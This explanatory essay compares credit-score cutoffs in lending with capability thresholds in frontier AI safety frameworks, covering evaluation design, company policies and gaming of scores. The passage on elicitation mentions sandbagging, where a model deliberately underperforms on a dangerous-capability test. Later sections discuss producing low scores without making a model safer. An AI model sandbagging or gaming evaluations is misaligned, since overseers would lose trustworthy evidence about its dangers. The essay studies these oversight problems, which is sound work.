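# What credit scoring teaches about single-number thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

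## How a score and a cutoff make a decision, in lending and in AI safety

A credit score summarizes a person's borrowing record in a single number, which ranks borrowers by their estimated chance of failing to repay. Lenders compare the number with a cutoff, the score at which their treatment of an applicant changes. The American company Fair Isaac, now FICO, pioneered credit scoring in the 1950s, and most US lenders still use its scores.

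Developers of the most capable AI systems now use a similar procedure. They run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Lenders have used their procedure for decades, and its failures are well documented, while AI developers have used theirs for a few years. How much lending can teach AI developers depends on how similar the two procedures are, and judging that requires looking at the parts of each.

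### From credit file to scorecard

A credit score is calculated from a person's credit file. In the United States, three companies known as credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect regular reports from lenders on each account a person holds: its type, opening date, limit, balance and payments. They also record bankruptcies, debts sent to collection agencies, and each lender's request to see the file. FICO sorts this information into five categories and publishes the approximate weight of each.

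| Category | Weight | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late payments (how recent, how severe, how frequent), bankruptcies, collections |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and the share of available credit in use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, and the average age |
| New credit | 10% | Recently opened accounts and recent applications |
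| Credit mix | 10% | Experience with cards, installment loans, mortgages and so on |

The weights are a kind of average, because the importance of any one item depends on the rest of the file. The score does not include income, though lenders often ask for it separately. A person must have an account at least six months old to get a score.

Commercial scoring companies keep their formulas confidential, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built its own scoring model for its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) and described how it did so. It obtained about 300,000 TransUnion files from June 2003, then looked at the same people's files 18 months later. Anyone with an account 90 days or more late, or in bankruptcy, repossession or collection, counted as "bad". Ninety days is also the usual line for default, meaning a borrower's failure to repay as agreed.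 Those who had paid on time, with at most one lapse of up to 30 days, counted as "good", and the Fed excluded everyone in between when it estimated the model. Over the 18 months, 28% turned out bad.

The builders then looked for facts in the 2003 files that predicted who would be a good or bad payer. TransUnion supplied 312 "characteristics", summary facts such as the age of a person's oldest account. The Federal Reserve divided each characteristic into ranges, called attributes, wherever the division separated good payers from bad by a statistically significant margin, and only if risk moved in one direction from each range to the next. It then selected 19 of the 312 characteristics by adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the prediction, until the next would have improved it too little.

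The result was three scorecards: one for people with two accounts or fewer, one for people with serious blemishes, and one for everybody else. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to ranges of each characteristic, and a person's score is the sum of the points for the ranges they fall in. On the card for people with few accounts, having five or more public records and derogatory accounts with over $100 owing lowers the score by 425 points, on a scale where 1,000 means good performance is certain.

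A bank that builds a scorecard from its own customers' records never learns how the applicants it turned away would have paid, so the modeler has to infer it. A typical sample contains at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the manual that examiners at this US bank supervisor use for credit card lenders (the text dates from 2007).

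### Turning odds into points

The Federal Reserve's scale is unusual. Most builders use logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum of contributions, one for each attribute. Odds here means the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults, so that odds of 30 to 1 imply one default among 31 borrowers. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, describes the last step: the modeler rescales the contributions and rounds them to whole numbers, which anyone can then add up by hand. The rescaling follows a standard formula:

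score = offset + (points to double the odds / ln 2) × ln(odds of repayment)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lender chooses how many points double the odds, and fixes the offset by matching one score to particular odds.

Suppose a lender wants a score of 600 to mean repayment odds of 30 to 1, and wants every additional 20 points to double the odds. The multiplier is then 20 / ln 2, or 28.85. Multiplying it by ln 30 (3.40) gives 98.1, so the offset must be 501.9 to bring the score to 600. For an applicant with estimated odds of 60 to 1, multiplying 28.85 by ln 60 (4.09) gives 118.1, and adding the offset gives a score of 620. The estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + odds), so it falls from 1 in 31 (3.2%) at 600 to 1 in 61 (1.6%) at 620.

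The same difference in score can therefore correspond to different changes in risk. On this scale, the chance of default falls by about three percentage points between scores of 580 and 600, but by less than one between 620 and 640.

The logarithm lets people add instead of multiply. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) includes a complete scorecard built on 10,459 home-equity credit records from FICO. A score of 500 means odds of repayment of 50 to 1, and 20 points again double the odds. Every applicant starts with 385 points, or odds slightly worse than even, which fits the data, in which 52% of borrowers defaulted. A borrower who is using more than about 59% of the available revolving credit loses 13 points, and one who is using no more than 26% gains 8. Everything else being equal, that 21-point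 gap means the lighter user's odds of repayment are a little more than double the heavier user's.

The numbers on the scale are a convention that varies between lenders. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) uses a proprietary set of 136,683 loans to fit a new model's output to the scale of an existing bureau score. In that data, a bureau score of about 650 corresponded to odds of 4.7 to 1 in favor of a good loan, or roughly an 18% chance of a bad one, and the odds doubled about every 30 points. A borrower who scores 650 on that scale is far riskier than one who scores 600 on the scale in the worked example.

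### Right order, wrong level

A score can rank borrowers correctly and still be wrong about how many of them will default. Calibration is how closely the predicted risk matches the rate at which the bad outcome occurs. In an FDIC example, a bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, but a bank that lends to people with that score finds 5 in 20. The ranking may still be correct, with higher scorers repaying more reliably than lower scorers, but a bank that priced those loans for a 5% failure rate would see 25% of them fail.

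Sinay and colleagues found a milder case. They first used the customary straight-line conversion from their model's raw output to points, aiming for odds of 4.7 to 1 at a score of 650. The observed odds near 650 were 6.6 to 1, so those borrowers were safer than their score implied. With a curved conversion, the odds were 4.3 to 1. Both conversions rank the borrowers in the same order, but they attach different risks to a given score.

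A lender can pick the best thousand applicants from their ranking alone, but to set an interest rate or keep losses under a limit, it also needs to know their level of risk.

### Two jobs for a cutoff

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual next step, in which the lender converts the score into an estimated probability of default and bases the decision on that. In the simplest case, the bank lends to applicants who score at or above the cutoff and refuses the rest.

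A lower cutoff brings in more customers but also more losses, and management has to weigh one against the other. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. It breaks even on borrowers whose odds of repaying are 40 to 1, which is a score of about 608 on the scale worked out above. A lender with different margins would set a different cutoff on the same scorecard. According to the FDIC, moving the cutoff is one of the most common responses when a model starts to perform worse, and often the easiest.

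A line of this sort is a deciding cutoff, which settles the outcome by itself. An applicant at 607 gets no loan, whatever else is true of them. Other cutoffs are scrutiny triggers, which only determine how closely somebody examines a case. Some banks, for example, have staff review applications by hand when the score falls within a certain band. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that US mortgage lenders used scores of 620 and 660 this way, changing how carefully they screened applicants at those points. A borrower at 615 could still get the mortgage, depending on what the lender found in screening.

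In practice, lenders mix the two. Some card issuers combine two scores in a grid. Applicants who pass both cutoffs get credit, those who fail both do not, and those who pass only one fall into a gray area where the bank relies on its own record of losses for each combination. Staff can also override a cutoff by approving someone below it or refusing someone above it. The FDIC warns examiners that a large number of overrides amounts to having no cutoff at all. To tell which job a bank's cutoff does, an outsider therefore needs to know both the written policy and how often staff depart from it.

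### From threat scenario to safeguard

For AI, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the process in general terms. It covers common practice among the Forum's members rather than any one company's procedure.

The Federal Reserve had 300,000 credit files to fit a statistical model to, but an AI developer has no such stock of past catastrophes. It starts instead with a threat scenario, a description of how someone might use its AI model to do severe harm, usually developed with specialists in the field. In one such scenario, a person with only basic technical training sets out to make a biological weapon. The developer then needs a test relevant to that scenario, and there are three common approaches, which differ a good deal in cost.

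The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an earlier one that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology question sets, the developer infers that it is acceptable too. This works for models that are well behind the leading ones, and it needs question sets hard enough that good and very good models still get different scores.

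A more direct approach looks for bottlenecks. For example, if experts think a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most novices, testers check whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures. If it cannot, the obstacle remains even when everyone has access to the model. This inference is only as reliable as the experts' choice of bottleneck.

The most expensive approach simulates a large part of the scenario. Novices attempt tasks that stand in for its core steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the success rates. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the model has doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%. Trials like this take time and many participants, and a small trial may miss a real effect.

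In all three, the result depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, training and repeated attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it poorly, or that it refused to answer a question it could have answered. It may also reflect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by the model or by the developer who runs it. A score can also be too high, for instance when the test questions were in the model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists precautions that include varied prompts, repeated runs, and the same prompting methods for every model in a comparison. Credit scoring has no close counterpart to elicitation, because a bureau records what a borrower has already done.

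Next the developer compares the result with a capability threshold. These thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI link levels of ability to safeguards. They are usually written in words rather than numbers. A typical one is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trial does not settle whether a rise from 20% to 40% in a simulated exercise counts as significant help. People have to decide that using expert judgment about the scenario, whereas a lender can interpret a score using a chart of past defaults at each score.

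Some frameworks require a specified set of safeguards or security measures for any model that reaches the threshold. Under others, the developer then assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and uses this second assessment to decide whether to release the model.

Cutoffs do both jobs in AI safety too. A developer may start with part of a question set and run the rest only if the early scores come close to an area of concern. It may then run bottleneck tests and, if those find no obstacle, a simulation. Each of these steps is a scrutiny trigger, because a high score leads only to more testing. A capability threshold is a deciding cutoff when reaching it brings the safeguards into force without further judgment.

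### The two processes side by side

In both lending and AI safety, someone benefits when the score falls on a particular side of the cutoff. That exposes both to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for changing it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in the 1970s with monetary policy in mind. A borrower might take out an installment loan she doesn't need because credit mix counts for a tenth of her score. This could raise her score without making her more likely to repay. A developer might adjust a model until it falls just short of the cutoff on one test, without reducing the ability the test was meant to detect.

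The borrower in that example wants a higher score, while the developer wants a lower one. The table lists this difference and four others. Its AI column gives the developer's preference because the developer has a product to release.

| | Credit scoring | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scored | A person who applies for credit or already has it | An AI model |
| Who does the scoring | A credit bureau with a scoring company's formula, or the lender with its own | Usually the developer of the model, sometimes with outside testers |
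| Preferred side of the cutoff | Above it, for approval and better terms | Below it, for fewer required safeguards and a quicker release |
| Outcome the score predicts | Default, usually payments 90 days or more late, within about two years | Severe harm that the model could make possible, with no fixed period |
| Who bears the cost of an error | The lender, if it approves a borrower who defaults; the applicant, if it refuses one who would have repaid | The public, if a test misses a dangerous ability; the developer and its customers, if safeguards prove unnecessary |

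## Which frontier AI decisions rest on a number

A bank that refuses every applicant who scores below 608 bases the decision on a single number. Very few decisions about frontier AI are made that way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks. Several of these frameworks include numbers, as do the laws that now require such frameworks, but how much of a decision depends on the number varies a great deal.

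### Counting operations

The plainest cutoffs are in legislation, and they are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not on its abilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) falls into the class "with systemic risk", though its developer may argue to the European Commission that it does not belong there. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

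A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The developer can calculate this before training starts, without testing anything.

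Crossing either threshold triggers scrutiny of a model but does not ban it. The European law requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both thresholds are rough, since a developer that learns to train more efficiently can get the same ability from fewer operations.

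Numbers also define the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the bar for "severe harm" much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, uses figures close to those in SB 53. Like "90 days late" in lending, all these figures specify what counts as the bad outcome, but not how likely a given model is to cause it.

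### Two release criteria that xAI dropped

One company, Grok developer xAI, did make numbers a condition of release. Its framework dated December 30, 2025 included two such criteria (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

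Neither criterion was a capability threshold in the usual sense. The answer rate measures how well a model's refusals and filters hold up, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass as long as it declined to share it. The limit is also looser than it looks, because if each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would get at least one answer 64% of the time. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 tests would have met the honesty criterion.

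xAI had already found a way around the honesty criterion, which an earlier edition of the framework also contained. Discussing a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, the company argued that its MASK results did not pose serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the criterion made no exception for intended use. xAI had also not disclosed whether it met the limit on restricted questions. The critic thought both thresholds "near-meaningless" in any case, since meeting them would be little evidence of safety. A lender would call what xAI did an override.

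The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 no longer includes either rate, which had been the clearest case of a numeric release rule in a company policy. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

### Levels defined in words

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a person could do with a model, or what the model could do alone. There are two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, and the table gives the wording for two of those areas. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system is one with strong defenses.

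| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

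"Counterfactual" here means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

The wording for the third area, AI self-improvement, does include a number. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also refers to a rate of progress. But no test measures such a rate directly, so someone has to estimate it, and two careful people could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

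Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its policy around critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which models, without safeguards, "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The level for manipulation, for example, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Before launching a model that has reached a relevant level outside the company, Google DeepMind reviews a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable. In April 2026 it added a lower set of tracked capability levels to catch less extreme risks earlier.

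A credit officer who had to approve "substantially reliable" borrowers would probably ask for a score.

### Biology scores and the committee that reads them

OpenAI gives each of its automated tests an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can find that the model has reached that level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials. The group bases its findings on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

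OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Astra on September 3, gives an example from biology. OpenAI used four tests for the High level, all about solving problems in the laboratory. Astra refused many of the questions, so the company reported each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
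|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra is 10 points above the cutoff if refusals count as correct and 17 points below it if they don't. OpenAI counts them as correct because it wants an upper bound on ability. That seems sensible, since an attacker may find a way past the refusals, but Astra is above the cutoff only because of this scoring choice.

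The evidence for the cutoffs is weak. Three of them estimate how well an expert at the 80th percentile does, from groups of 36, 19 and 12 specialists. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends heavily on the best two or three. The tests also compare Astra with experts, while the High level concerns how much the model helps novices. OpenAI tests hands-on troubleshooting because it assumes this is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. That is plausible, but no score on these tests can confirm it.

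Three of the four results were above their cutoffs, and OpenAI treated Astra as High. It called this a precaution, saying that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative and that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. The results supported a High rating, but people who knew each test's weaknesses decided how far to trust them.

### How Astra reached Critical

In cybersecurity, OpenAI had to apply a threshold with no numeric cutoff. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, gave the first public notice that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first OpenAI model to do so.

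Part of the evidence was Astra's score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and earns credit for 16 steps toward taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that the perfect score was inflated, because Astra's training data might have included these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one and used that to get in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about.

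The trials on real products were more telling. OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took at most 12 hours to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

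Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

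The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had evidence from one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's result on the best-defended targets was negative. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued from the same evidence that Astra fell short. OpenAI took the stricter reading, at some disadvantage to itself, since it had already delayed parts of the model's development and release.

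The label's requirements were also open to judgment. The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra after an earlier security incident, and it restarted the main one on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days after that, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Reaching the threshold therefore led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI decided to release the model based on its own judgment of those safeguards.

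### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic had tried to bind itself more firmly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of the frontier safety frameworks, required stricter safeguards at each capability threshold. The company also presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped much of this in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026.

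Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

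In cases like this, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. That protected against misuse of its own models but did little to persuade other companies and governments to act, which was another purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would serve as a public signal, but the signal is weak when the company is unsure whether the model has crossed it.

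Besides ambiguity, Anthropic's reasons included a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. It gave the example of a security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, that the research organization RAND had judged "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so could oblige the company to adopt very costly measures or even pause.

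Version 3.0 keeps capability thresholds but ties fewer commitments to them. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. The most demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause harm, and the safeguards in place, then assesses the overall risk. Outside experts review it in some circumstances.

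Williams and Freund consider the commitment to pause the largest loss. They expect its removal to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses sends an alarming message that others may act on. It will not have the same effect if it concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that other developers will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, without copying its new reports.

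It is debatable how much protection was lost, because the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and after a negative first reaction they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. That is a fair argument about Anthropic's candor, but it is less reassuring about thresholds, because it suggests that a developer will keep a deciding cutoff only while it can tolerate the decision the cutoff forces.

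### Thresholds for risk instead of ability

Risk Reports bring Anthropic closer to an older proposal, the risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that capability thresholds are a stand-in for what people care about, which is how much harm a model is likely to cause. A risk threshold would limit that likely harm directly. For instance, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

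Suppose a company set its limit at a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of an attack costing $1 billion. A weaker model that anyone could download and modify might exceed that limit, while a very capable model available only to vetted customers might not. A threshold based on ability alone would rank the more capable model as riskier. Banks similarly set loan terms by multiplying the chance of default by the amount they would lose.

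Banks can do so because they have records of many defaults. Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base the decision on. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk thresholds playing a more direct part if the estimates improved. Anthropic's version 3.0 moves toward assessing overall risk without waiting for better estimates, and sets no fixed limit at which the company must stop.

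Outside assessors have begun to score the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, which indicates how far even the best framework was from what other hazardous industries put in writing. The scorecard is much like a lender's, except that its builders had no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the weights, so a score of 34% does not mean that a framework would catch a third of the dangers.

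Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices more broadly, ranked Anthropic first, five months after the company dropped the pause commitment. It gave a failing grade to xAI, the company that had published numeric release criteria, so a number in a policy evidently doesn't guarantee a good safety record.

### Where a low score ends the inquiry

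The term "single-number" is accurate for decisions based on compute thresholds, and was nearly accurate for those based on xAI's two rates. In the other decisions, a score can settle the matter only if it is low. At OpenAI, a high score leads to more tests, expert trials and argument. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, however, its framework allows the advisory group to conclude that the model has not reached the level and ask for nothing more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

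OpenAI concluded that it need not treat Astra as Critical in biology because the model stayed below the indicative threshold on all four tests that stand in for designing new pathogens. One of these tests involves predicting how changes to a protein alter its function. Astra scored 0.40 on it, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI had set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing one was difficult. If the right threshold had been 0.35, Astra would have exceeded it.

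The credit-scoring problems therefore matter most where a developer uses a low score to show that a model is safe enough. An error there is also the hardest to notice, because nobody orders the further tests that might reveal it. But developers can use scores this way only for a limited time. As models improve, they score too high on one quick test after another for those tests to show that they are safe enough, as Anthropic found in biology.

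## How those being scored change what is measured

If a low score can end the inquiry into a model's dangers, it matters how easily someone could produce one without making the model safer. Lenders have long had the reverse problem, because applicants want high scores and have several ways to get them without becoming more likely to repay. Lenders also adapt to scores, sometimes by neglecting information that no bureau reports, but applicants' behavior shows the problem most clearly.

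Some steps applicants take to raise their scores also make them better borrowers. On the home-equity scorecard described earlier, a borrower who cuts her card balances from 70% of her limit to 20% gains 21 points. She also owes less, so a lender has good reason to consider her less risky. Other steps raise the score without changing the risk. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy people open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period just to improve their scores.

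Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use "gaming" to mean a tactic that breaks no rule but brings an advantage nobody intended. Their example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used that number to choose pupils, parents would soon fill their attics with unread books, which would raise the count without making the children any better prepared.

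### Renting a stranger's payment history

American cardholders can add an "authorized user" to an account, who may spend on it but has no legal duty to repay. The account's full history then appears in that person's credit file, including the years before they joined. Since 1975, a Federal Reserve rule has required lenders who consider credit history to count authorized-user accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse. Women had complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. But lenders generally reported authorized users to the bureaus without marking which were spouses, so FICO's formula treated them all alike.

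In 2007 companies began to sell this status to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. A customer paid $1,000 to $2,000 to join the account of someone with a long, clean record, and the account holder earned about $200 a month. The customer never received a card or an account number.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Avery, Brevoort and Canner, estimated in *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010) how much a borrower could gain from being an authorized user on someone else's account. They used the credit files and scoring model from the Fed's 2007 report to Congress, with scores converted to percentiles, so a score of 25 means a quarter of people score the same or lower. One point on this scale equals roughly five FICO points. Of the 232,467 people with enough history to score, 35% were already authorized users on at least one account. This ordinary sharing raised their scores by only 0.49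 points on average, and the median change was zero.

The economists then added an imaginary account to each of the 232,467 files. It dated from March 1987, had a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance, and had never had a late payment. They chose an unusually old account with a high limit to get a reasonable upper bound on the gain. The table shows the results for everyone and for four overlapping groups. Subprime, near-prime and prime are lenders' names for bands of rising creditworthiness.

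| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Rough gain in FICO points | Subprime borrowers who moved up a band or more | Near-prime borrowers who moved up a band or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 | 28% | 35% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 | 50% | 74% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 | 43% | 74% |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 | 17 | 19% | 23% |
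| Two or more late payments in the past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 | 8% | 3% |

People with bad records gained some points, but rarely enough to reach the next band. The large effects were among people with short records, for whom one good account makes up much of the data the model uses. Scores fell for about 1% of people because the extra account moved them off the scorecard for short records and onto one where they compared badly.

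Avery and colleagues did not try to count how many people had paid to be added to an account. In a credit file, a stranger's account looks the same as a spouse's. Their figures therefore show how much opportunity there was for the practice, but not how much damage it did.

### What FICO changed

FICO initially planned to stop giving borrowers points for being authorized users, according to a June 2007 report by the real estate news service Inman (2007).

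The Federal Reserve economists tested a fix of this kind by rebuilding their model without authorized-user accounts. They measured accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all scores, between the share of bad payers and the share of good payers at or below a given score. The statistic barely changed for the population as a whole, from 57.1 to 57.0, but fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two accounts or fewer. Authorized-user accounts therefore helped the model predict repayment by people with few accounts, who also stood to gain the most from faking them.

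The plan failed for a legal reason. According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, several banks told FICO that they relied on its score to comply with the rule about spouses and would not use a version that ignored authorized-user accounts. On July 31, 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that its new formula, FICO 08, would count those accounts after all, using a method that "materially" reduced the effect of tampering. The announcement did not explain the method, which the company was seeking to patent.

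Under older versions, joining the account of someone with a better payment record could add as much as 400 points, an extreme case far above the averages in the Federal Reserve's simulation. FICO 08 gave a much smaller boost. But a FICO vice president, Tom Quinn, told American Banker that abuse was still possible because the company could not tell a relative from a stranger. He also accepted that the change would hold back genuine users, as many as 50 million people.

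VantageScore, a rival score owned by the three bureaus, had never counted authorized users. Its chief executive disputed the banks' view that the law required a scoring model to count them.

### When gaming pays

Hardt and colleagues turned this contest into a mathematical game with two moves. The scorer publishes a rule for accepting people. Each applicant then decides whether to change his features (the facts that the rule uses), knowing the rule and what each change would cost. He does so only if

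cost of reaching the cutoff < value of being accepted

In this model, the scorer tries to judge applicants correctly as they were before they changed anything. Every change therefore counts as gaming, even when a borrower really pays down her debt.

The lender in the earlier example, which earned $100 on a repaid loan and lost $4,000 on a default, broke even at a cutoff score of 608. Suppose the loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and each extra point costs $20 to fake. (Based on the simulated gain, a piggybacking fee of $1,000 to $2,000 is about $10 to $21 a point for someone with two accounts or fewer.) Anybody up to 49 points short of the cutoff will pay to reach it, since 49 points cost $980. The lender's weakest customer now has a true score of 559, with repayment odds of about 7 to 1. Loans to people with that true score lose about $400 each on average.

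The lender can respond by raising the cutoff to 657. An applicant with a true score of 608 will still pay $980 to reach it. One with a true score of 607 would have to pay $1,000, which is all the loan is worth to him, so he doesn't raise his score. The lender gets exactly the customers it originally wanted.

To account for faking, the lender has to know roughly how hard it is. Hardt and colleagues showed that a scorer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when this difficulty has a simple form, such as when reaching a given state is equally hard from any starting point. Without such restrictions, the problem is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of how hard gaming was for spammers was well off.

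### Who pays for the higher cutoff

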